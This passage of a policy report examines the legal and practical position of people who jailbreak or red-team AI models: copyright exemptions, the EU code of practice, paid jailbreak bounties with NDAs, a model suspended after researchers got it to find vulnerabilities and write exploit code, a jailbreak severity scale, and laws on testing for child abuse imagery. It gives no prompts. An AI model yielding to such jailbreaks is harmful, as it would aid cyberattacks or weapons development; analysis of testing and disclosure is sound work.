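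The National Telecommunications and Information Administration sent its advice in September, in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the agency was willing to support an AI exemption modelled on the existing one for security research.

The Copyright Office nevertheless refused in October because it concluded that section 1201 probably does not cover common jailbreaking methods. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to address the researchers' concerns. The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the research.

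In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, HackerOne welcomed the ruling because it reduced the legal risk, but regretted that it fell short of full protection. That seems fair. The refusal may have been more useful than an exemption in one respect, because exemptions come with conditions, and a tester who failed to meet one could have faced a legal claim. The Office's reasoning applies to anyone who only types prompts, whether or not they qualify as a researcher.

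The remaining gap concerns AI research that requires bypassing encryption for a purpose other than security, which section 1201 probably still forbids, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. Suppose a phone app contains an encrypted model that ranks job applicants. A researcher who owns the phone could probably decrypt the model to look for a security flaw under the existing exemption, but would have no exemption for decrypting it to find out whether it discriminates against women.

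### The copyright review of 2026–27

The next review began in June 2026, and petitions were due on 24 August. The Copyright Office issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office reviewed 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and intends to recommend renewing all but the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through the full process again. The renewed exemptions would last from October 2027 to October 2030.

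The exemption for good-faith security research is among those due for renewal. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists no exemption for AI testing, as expected after the 2024 refusal. The list mentions "jailbreaking" several times, but there the word means removing a manufacturer's restrictions on the software that a phone, television or similar device can run.

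The Office also received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, which it grouped with the medical-device exemption into ten proposed classes. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, names six of the ten: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, two classes on video games, and repair. None of the six concerns AI testing, but the four he does not name could include one that would help AI testers.

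AI does come up in connection with an exemption for text and data mining, which the Office intends to renew. The exemption lets researchers at non-profit universities analyse large collections of books or films, and Gayed quotes the Office as saying that this includes bypassing digital locks to assemble training data for a model. An academic may therefore have a clearer right to break a digital lock to build an AI system than to check a finished one for bias.

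Supporters' first comments on the ten classes were due on 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and final replies are due on 22 March. Any new exemption would probably take effect in October 2027.

### Model terms written since 2025

The 2024 proposal included little about what should happen to a tester's report after it was written. Many of the same authors addressed this in March 2025 in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues. They recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, rules of engagement for researchers, and disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and include a legal safe harbour, for which they supplied template wording. They also called for shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone affected, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

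This last recommendation would help the hypothetical tester, who has to warn two developers, because a shared body could pass the report to both. The tester would still need a safe harbour from each developer.

HackerOne published its own framework for AI research in January 2026. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, reports that the framework is voluntary and also covers people who study safety and other "unexpected" behaviour in AI. This wider coverage fills the main gap in HackerOne's earlier statement.

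A company that adopts HackerOne's framework agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to refrain from legal action, to make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. These promises apply only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a bank that builds its chatbot on another company's model cannot make them on behalf of that model's developer. The company does not promise to keep a tester's account open. Testers also have to check whether the developer has adopted the framework.

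*Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month by Miles Brundage and colleagues, instead proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information that ordinary customers never see. These auditors may find problems that prompting would not reveal, such as a company's failure to follow its own procedures. But they work under an agreement with the developer that settles their access, confidentiality duties and usually their pay before they begin. Someone who tests a public chatbot uninvited has no such agreement, and even a good audit system would not change that person's legal position.

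### The European Union's code of practice

The strongest promise to testers appears in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

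Under that chapter, developers agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their models after release. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. This promise covers both lawsuits and account suspensions, and Longpre and colleagues had asked for protection from both.

The evaluators must meet conditions similar to those in the 2024 proposal. They may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws, but the developer can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. It can insist on a longer delay only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially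 increase the risk. Without this limit, a developer could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by saying it was still working on a fix.

Free access also reduces the cost of testing. If the hypothetical tester had been one of these evaluators, they would not have paid the $1,200 in usage fees, but their 60 hours of work would still have been unpaid unless someone else funded it.

But developers select the evaluators, using their own published criteria. The promise against retaliation seems to protect only the people selected, so a customer who tests without applying probably cannot rely on it. An evaluator also probably could not enforce the promise directly in court, since the developer makes it by signing a code that the European Commission supervises. An evaluator who lost an account could complain to the Commission's AI Office, but might wait a long time to get it back.

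### State bills and reports of incidents

American states have mostly regulated AI developers and have not addressed testers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on frontier AI in August 2026 and found that none contained a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. The omission affects both people who use a model to look for flaws in other software and people who test the model itself.

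One of the ten, Michigan's House Bill 4668, would make large developers plan for several "critical risks", including a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". The bill places no duty on researchers, but it could lead developers to restrict their work. A security researcher might use a chatbot to sort through scan results, which can look to the developer much like preparation for an attack. A developer that must prevent such attacks has a reason to block the request or close the account, and the bill gives it no reason to make an exception for honest researchers. It is hard to say how often this would happen, but a legislature could reduce the risk by stating that good-faith research is not a cyberattack.

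Laws on reporting incidents mostly concern companies rather than testers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It exempts these reports from public-records requests, so a company can describe what went wrong without disclosing the details to competitors or the press. The Act also protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but this protection does not cover outside testers because they are not employees.

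Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the same office, which could help testers when a developer ignores their messages. But a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone would usually fall outside the Act's definition of an incident, and the Act gives the person who reports it no defence if the developer sues over the testing or closes their account.

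## Reporting a jailbreak in 2026: paid programmes with secrecy terms and open channels without pay

No law yet gives testers of closed AI models much protection, so what happens to a jailbreak report depends mainly on the developer that receives it. By August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both companies paid for jailbreaks that drew out information about biological threats, but required testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic also accepted reports of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, but it neither paid for these nor required an NDA.

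### The paid programmes for biological jailbreaks

Anthropic has raised its rewards several times. In 2024, its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered selected researchers up to $15,000 to break an unreleased safety system. A later round offered up to $25,000 for defeating safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By May 2026, its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and accepted applications all year.

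The target is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that Anthropic runs alongside its models to block dangerous requests and answers. Accepted testers receive a list of harmful biological questions and look for a technique that gets detailed answers across the list. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale, but it does not share the grading rubric and alone decides the payment. A tester whose jailbreak gets good answers to half the questions therefore cannot predict whether it will earn $15,000 or nothing.

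Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the programme covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the May terms mention only biological threats. A jailbreak that produces chemical-weapon instructions, like the one Barton-Cooper sent to SpaceXAI, might therefore not qualify.

Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to a copy of its latest model and filters, for authorised testing only. If the hypothetical tester had been accepted before starting, they would have avoided the usage fees for that model. The programme does not repay fees already spent.

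The NDA allows participants to say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not reveal the test questions, details of the filters, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

OpenAI's programme works more like a contest. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five biology questions. The prompt had to work in a fresh chat in the Codex desktop app without setting off its moderation system. Only the first complete success would earn the $25,000, though OpenAI could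 choose to pay smaller sums for partial success.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA. Under the original GPT-5.5 terms, the NDA covered every prompt, model answer, finding and communication.

OpenAI pays more for the most serious flaws in its ordinary software than for a universal biological jailbreak. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional critical flaw can earn a base reward of up to $100,000. But most critical flaws in the company's main products earn at most $30,000 before bonuses, which is less than the jailbreak reward. The two kinds of work need different skills, so the rewards are weak evidence of which flaw OpenAI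 considers more dangerous.

If the hypothetical tester's two developers were Anthropic and OpenAI, the tester could in theory earn $35,000 from one and $50,000 from the other for a jailbreak that met both companies' conditions. But a tester who submitted it to Anthropic first would apparently need Anthropic's permission to show it to OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the tester's position under both NDAs legally ambiguous. The companies can share such findings with each other under an agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how often they do. For now, a tester who has signed an NDA cannot tell whether the other company has received a warning.

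### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's unpaid cyber programme began after a dispute with the US government. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

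On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

People still disagree about whether the jailbreak justified this. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable access. Officials described the report's source as a highly credible partner. Anthropic says that all the models it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request and without pay. She told The Atlantic that the behaviour was "the model working as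 intended" (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but its comparison is specific enough for others to check, and Moussouris's reading supports it.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops more of ordinary users' harmless coding requests.

The company launched a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 at about the same time and said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels day and night. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe terms that let anyone submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers.

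### The severity scale that followed

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners also began drafting a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, because companies and officials had no agreed way to rate them. Anthropic's published draft runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

The grade combines four scores. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth counts how many kinds of target or attack it works for. Ease of weaponization reflects how much skill and effort someone who knows the technique would need to mount an attack. Discoverability reflects how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

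A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets an overall grade of 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's finding would presumably score low if weaker models can do the same work.

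Anthropic can raise the calculated grade but not lower it. This limits one way of playing down a finding, but the company still chooses the four scores that produce the grade.

The discoverability score could also encourage testers to publish. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0, while one that is already public gets the full score. This difference makes sense as a measure of danger, since more people can use a public technique. But Anthropic plans to set the urgency of its response by the overall grade, so a tester who keeps a method confidential may wait longer for a fix than one who posts it online. The company could avoid rewarding publication by also giving confidential reports a fixed deadline.

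CNAS proposes moving more of this work to the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models, judge their severity and authorise disclosure. Testers could then report to agencies with no product to defend. The plan would also give more influence to a government that had just forced a model offline over a jailbreak whose severity is still disputed.

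### Developers that leave jailbreaks out

Most other programmes exclude jailbreaks, including the public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers problems such as hidden text on a web page that takes control of a user's AI agent. Such an attack must work at least half the time to count. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy.

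Google explained in more detail why it excludes jailbreaks from its paid programme. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, wrote that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, and that a model may have an unlimited number of them. Google also pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. These are real difficulties for a paid programme, but they matter much less for an unpaid channel, which could accept both reports when two people send slightly different versions of one prompt.

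Google now sends people who find jailbreaks to the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, the "thumbs-down" button let them label an answer as unsafe, but Google did not acknowledge the report or offer a way to follow up. On a separate form for legal complaints, Google warned that it might take no action. Both tools collect complaints about a particular answer and have no place to explain a method that works on hundreds of questions.

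Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta also excludes jailbreaks and that SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address. They cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices. In summer 2026 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment. The grade covers much more than reporting channels, so it doesn't show that only two of the three had a programme for jailbreaks.

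Anthropic has some less visible routes, including a form on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page where anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological information, with no mention of payment or an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore exaggerate when they say a researcher outside the bounty has nowhere to take such a finding. It is less clear whether the form is safe to use, because it comes with no promise about lawsuits or accounts.

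Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites jailbreak reports by email and promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. But it excludes adversarial testing of models, so a tester who emails a jailbreak cannot count on that promise.

In the table below, the details for Anthropic's cyber programme, Meta and SpaceXAI come mostly from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The rest come from the developers' own pages.

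| Channel | Scope | Payment | Who may enter | Secrecy | Legal protection | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal biological jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 and free model access | Accepted applicants | NDA, even after a fix | Permission to test the supplied model; no stated promise not to sue | Anthropic, with a private rubric |
| Anthropic, Cyber Jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Anyone | No NDA; publication after agreeing on timing | No stated promise not to sue | Anthropic, with a published draft scale |
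| Anthropic, public form | Universal biological jailbreaks | None stated | Anyone | No stated NDA | None stated | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal biological jailbreaks | Up to $50,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA | None in the announcement | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other abuse; jailbreaks excluded | Rewards for valid reports | Open to the public | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | OpenAI |
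| Google, AI bug bounty | AI security flaws; jailbreaks excluded | Rewards for valid reports | Open to the public | Reasonable notice before publication | No specific promise for jailbreaks | Google |
| Meta and SpaceXAI, security programmes | Conventional security flaws; jailbreaks excluded | None for jailbreaks | No entry for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks | Doubtful for jailbreaks | No grading of jailbreaks |

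### Why Anthropic's two programmes cannot show what payment does

Anthropic pays for biological jailbreaks and requires secrecy, while its programme for cyber jailbreaks is unpaid and allows publication. The two programmes differ in too many other ways for this contrast to show that payment explains the secrecy or that unpaid testers are more open.

A software company can repair a vulnerability after a jailbroken model finds it, but nobody can recall instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen once they have spread. Security researchers also have decades of experience with coordinated disclosure and expect to publish, so Anthropic may have thought few of them would accept an NDA.

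The biology programme also selects its testers from applicants and gives them the dangerous questions, while the cyber programme is open to anyone. If the biology testers later published less, the reason could be the reward, the NDA, the selection or their own caution about biological information.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the contrast better than the severity of the harm does. After the suspension, Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle cyber reports, but it faced no similar crisis over biology. The timing fits this explanation, although Anthropic has not given it as its reason.

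Even a rough comparison would need submission counts, and neither company gives any on its programme pages. Both advertise their maximum rewards but not the total they have paid. Google publishes some figures, but for a bounty that excludes jailbreaks. It received more than 140 reports about generative AI in the first year and paid over $50,000. About one report in six led to a product change.

A fair test would use one kind of jailbreak on one model. The developer could offer a reward to a random half of the testers and let half of each group publish after a fix. Counting valid reports and later publications in all four groups would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the NDA.

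Other programmes show that a company can pay without demanding permanent secrecy. In the rules for its paid software bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish after agreeing on the timing and says it will never stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Brown and Jaycox describe Google's approach as "we buy bugs, not silence", although researchers must give Google time to fix a flaw if they want a reward. So the developers chose to require an NDA in the biology programmes, perhaps sensibly, but paying testers did not make it necessary.

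### What testers did with their findings

Some testers publish on X, formerly Twitter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers prefer this to signing an NDA, but they don't give a number.

Others decline to join. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, most reactions on the technology forum Hacker News were critical. Commenters objected that participants could not speak about their work and had no recourse if OpenAI rejected it. One wrote that the bounty was well within their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many qualified testers stayed away, because critics have more reason to comment than people who are content to apply. Participants can say little in public to correct that impression, because the NDA covers their findings and communications.

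Testers who write directly to a company may get no answer. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from SpaceXAI, even though he had used the address the company gives for problems with its models.

Even an acknowledged report may not lead to a lasting fix. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 December, describes a researcher who worked with staff of Carnegie Mellon University's computer emergency response team to find seven jailbreaks for large language models, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked both as resolved. The researcher says that one later worked again with identical prompts and that the company did not answer his messages about it. This is one man's account, and the fix may have worked for a while and then failed after an update, but an outside tester cannot find that out without a reply from the company.

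Companies that do not make the models also run contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' AI models. A contest gives testers a clear invitation and a chance of payment, but it is less useful to someone who has already found a jailbreak elsewhere.

### Secrecy before and after a fix

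There is a strong case for keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed, because people already misuse jailbreaks and a published method that still worked would help them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian criminals have used jailbreaks for cyberattacks.

Some details may need to stay secret for longer. A model's answer to a question about a pathogen remains dangerous after the developer blocks the prompt that produced it. Publishing the test questions would help people prepare for the test, and a description of the filters could help someone find a new way around them. The case iGuRu.gr reports is another reason for caution, because a company may be wrong when it says it has fixed a jailbreak.

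But that case is also a good argument against permanent secrecy. The researcher could tell the public that the old prompts still worked, whereas a participant in Anthropic's paid programme would need the company's consent to say the same, which it would have little reason to give. Without independent reports, customers and governments have to rely on the developer's account of how well its safeguards work.

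Permanent secrecy also leaves other developers exposed to the same technique, and it can drive away testers who would have accepted a delay in publication. Moussouris, quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay them. Her objection is strongest for rejected reports, because a developer that considers a jailbreak too minor to reward has a weaker case for requiring the tester to keep it secret.

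Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a compromise in which an NDA would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but testers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. The hypothetical tester could then announce that a universal jailbreak had worked on two models and that one company took four months to fix it, without publishing the prompt. This would protect the dangerous details nearly as well as current NDAs do and give the public most of the information it needs.

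Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Anthropic's view that, without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. A reward may well compete with such offers. But a tester who would sell to criminals is not acting in good faith, so this argument does not show how a reward affects someone who only wants the flaw fixed.

### Whether developers fear written warnings

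Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies ignore reports because a written record could hurt them in court. If someone used a jailbroken model to plan an attack, a victim who sued the developer for negligence would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care. A report of the same jailbreak from six months earlier would help show that the company knew about the danger and could have acted. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this prospect could discourage developers from documenting risks at all.

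Ignoring a report gives the company limited protection, though. The tester keeps a copy, and an automated reply helps prove that the message arrived. A jury might well think worse of a company that never opened a warning than of one that investigated it and responded slowly. But a company probably has most reason to fear its own records, such as an engineer's note confirming that the jailbreak works and that a fix would take months, and it can avoid creating that note by not investigating.

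A non-disclosure agreement bars the tester from speaking publicly, but a court can generally still order the company to hand over the report.

The evidence for this motive is indirect. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, and withdrew its support after a public backlash. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but it also runs one of the few programmes that accept jailbreaks. Anthropic lobbied against the bill and still uses a similar NDA. Small safety teams and large numbers of poor reports could explain much of the silence just as well.

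If fear of liability does matter, lawmakers could reduce it by treating a developer's choice to investigate reports promptly as evidence of reasonable care. A general shield against liability would be worse, because it would also remove one of the developer's reasons to fix the flaw.

### FLARE-AI and a shared place to report

A tester with a jailbreak that affects several companies currently has to find and fill in a separate form for each. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Nine systems allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only three let people report anonymously, which matters to testers who would otherwise have to identify themselves as having broken the developer's terms.

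Longpre and colleagues then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Testers wanted a short form, while those receiving reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Some of the testers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

The resulting system, FLARE-AI, is meant to satisfy both groups. Testers state what kind of flaw they have found and then see only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory. The system also includes guidance on material that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse images. It produces a standard machine-readable report, which the tester can download or send to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once.

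The hypothetical tester could use FLARE-AI to warn both developers with one report and spend less time on paperwork. They could report anonymously, although a developer might still identify them by searching its logs for the prompts in the report. FLARE-AI does not pay testers or protect them from lawsuits, and it cannot require a company to reply. It is also of little use to someone who has already signed an NDA covering the finding.

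FLARE-AI became available in July 2026 and can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which has handled software flaws since 1988. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project early-stage and gave no figures for its use. They want an independent organisation to go further by grading reports, setting a deadline for publication and publishing statistics on how quickly each developer fixes its models. It would also pay testers from a fund that all participating developers contribute to, so a tester could earn a reward without promising one company to keep the findings secret permanently.

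## Testing for child sexual abuse images: where a company's permission is not enough

The developer of an image generator might publish a safe harbour and invite anyone to check whether the model will produce sexual images of children. This permission protects testers from claims of breach of contract and hacking, because both depend on what the developer allows. But if the model produces such an image, the tester has made something that may be illegal to create or keep, and the developer's consent is no defence.

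The developer's own staff have the same problem. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers said that criminal liability stopped developers from testing their models for this material, so the images could be removed only after someone had made and shared them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets such images taken down, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 a year earlier. Each report concerns one web page. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the most severe category grew from 41% to 56% of the total.

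### How strict the liability is

Longpre and colleagues, who built the FLARE-AI reporting system, class child sexual abuse images as a matter of strict liability, which means that prosecutors do not have to prove a guilty state of mind about some part of the offence. For example, a driver who breaks the speed limit without noticing is still guilty.

The label is only partly accurate here, because the main US federal possession offences apply to people who possess the images "knowingly". Someone with no idea that a file is on their computer is not guilty, but a tester who asked for the image and looked at the result does know. Good faith is no defence, because the offences apply regardless of why the person wanted the image.

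Section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers obscene computer-generated images of children, has a narrow defence to possession. It protects a person who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. This might help someone who produced one image by accident, but not a tester who planned to run hundreds of prompts. A tester who emailed a copy to the developer as evidence would lose the defence.

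In English law, a person charged with possessing an indecent image of a child under the Criminal Justice Act 1988 can try to prove a legitimate reason for having it. The Protection of Children Act 1978 has no such general defence for making an image, and a tester who generates one is making it. For this offence, the courts require a deliberate act and knowledge that the result is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. A tester who sets out to learn whether a model will produce such an image will usually meet both requirements.

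The 1978 Act protects people who need to make an image to prevent or investigate crime, as well as the intelligence agencies. The *Online Safety Act 2023* added a defence for Ofcom, the communications regulator. A tester could argue that finding a flaw prevents crime, but would have to prove that making the image was necessary for that purpose. The Home Office evidently did not think testers should rely on this argument, since it described companies in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) as "legally blocked" from such testing or facing significant legal risk.

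A new offence may add to the risk. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Ministers were targeting image models that offenders have retrained to produce such images. But a "thing" includes "information in electronic form", which could arguably cover a jailbreak written to get these images out of an ordinary model. Sending that jailbreak to the developer might then count as supplying it. The tester could again argue that the purpose was to prevent crime, but the section has no general defence of good reason. Section 72 was not yet in force in August 2026.

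### The American ruling on possession at home

A recent US case may help testers less than it first appears to. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce thousands of realistic sexual images of children, and with sending some to a minor. On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). The court found section 1466A unconstitutional as applied to obscene virtual images that Anderegg kept at home. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) says the judges considered themselves bound by two Supreme Court precedents, *Stanley v. Georgia* and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*.

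The ruling gives a tester little protection. It concerned possession, so it did not establish a right to produce or distribute the images. It also applies only inside the home, which excludes a university laboratory or a company's office. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* adds that the images must not depict a particular child. A tester cannot know this beforehand, because a model trained on photographs of real people may reproduce someone's face.

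The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it may not last. Judge John Lee, who wrote it, invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the precedents, as Gullon-Scott (2026) reports in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain*. Gullon-Scott adds that the constitutional protection behind the ruling has no real counterpart in the United Kingdom.

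### Proposals for an American safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI, has made the most sustained case for protecting this kind of testing. In *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, published by Tech Policy Press, she writes that red teams work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while the offenders they imitate ignore the law. She says companies may sincerely want to improve their models but face legal risk in doing so.

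Industry guidance contains the same tension. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* recommends that tests reflect how offenders try to misuse a system, but also that testers stay within the law. A developer can partly meet both aims by switching off the image generator and checking whether its filters catch a request. An outside tester usually cannot, because they can only find out whether the safeguards failed by receiving the image. Even a refused request may carry some legal risk, since attempting a crime can itself be a crime.

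Tech Policy Press reports that some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing abuse material. But a state cannot excuse anyone from a federal offence, so a tester who follows Arkansas law could still face a federal charge.

In January 2026, after SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, Pfefferkorn called in the New York Times for immediate congressional hearings and a legal safe harbour. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes a passage in which she wrote that current law fails to protect "good-intentioned testers" or to distinguish them properly from malicious users. Newser reports that she compared the situation with security research before the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy.

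The Justice Department could issue a similar policy on abuse images without waiting for Congress. It would be weaker than a statute, for the same reasons as the 2022 policy. The department would also have to explain how the policy fits with its tough public position. Lisa Monaco, who had announced the 2022 policy, said when prosecutors charged Anderegg that "CSAM [child sexual abuse material] generated by AI is still CSAM" (US Department of Justice, *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*). She was talking about offenders, but testers have no written assurance that prosecutors would treat them differently.

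Pfefferkorn wants the safe harbour to be narrow, and she describes it mainly as protection for companies that test their own models. It would remove their excuse for not testing. Congress's wording would determine whether it also covered outside testers.

### Britain's authorised testers

The British government chose to let ministers authorise testers. Its Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests of tools built to generate abuse images. On 12 November 2025, the government proposed a broader power to authorise tests of any technology that might produce abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of adults made without their consent. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could otherwise be "liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

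The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* factsheets record that the bill became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 of the Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test technology for prohibited material. Section 112 lists the offences the defence can cover, including making and possessing indecent images of children and the new image-generator offence. Ministers can change the list, and the power extends to Scotland and Northern Ireland.

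The Act's commencement section brought both provisions into force on 29 June 2026, but they only allow ministers to create the defence. A tester cannot use it until both Houses of Parliament have approved regulations and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. The government does not appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026, so a British tester who generates an illegal image is probably in the same legal position as before the Act.

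The Act refers to "persons", so ministers could in principle authorise an individual. Their announcement mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and the Home Office memorandum refers to organisations with a legitimate need to test. Officials in government departments could also qualify. Parliament would vote on the regulations but not on who receives an authorisation, which the Home Office regards as an administrative matter.

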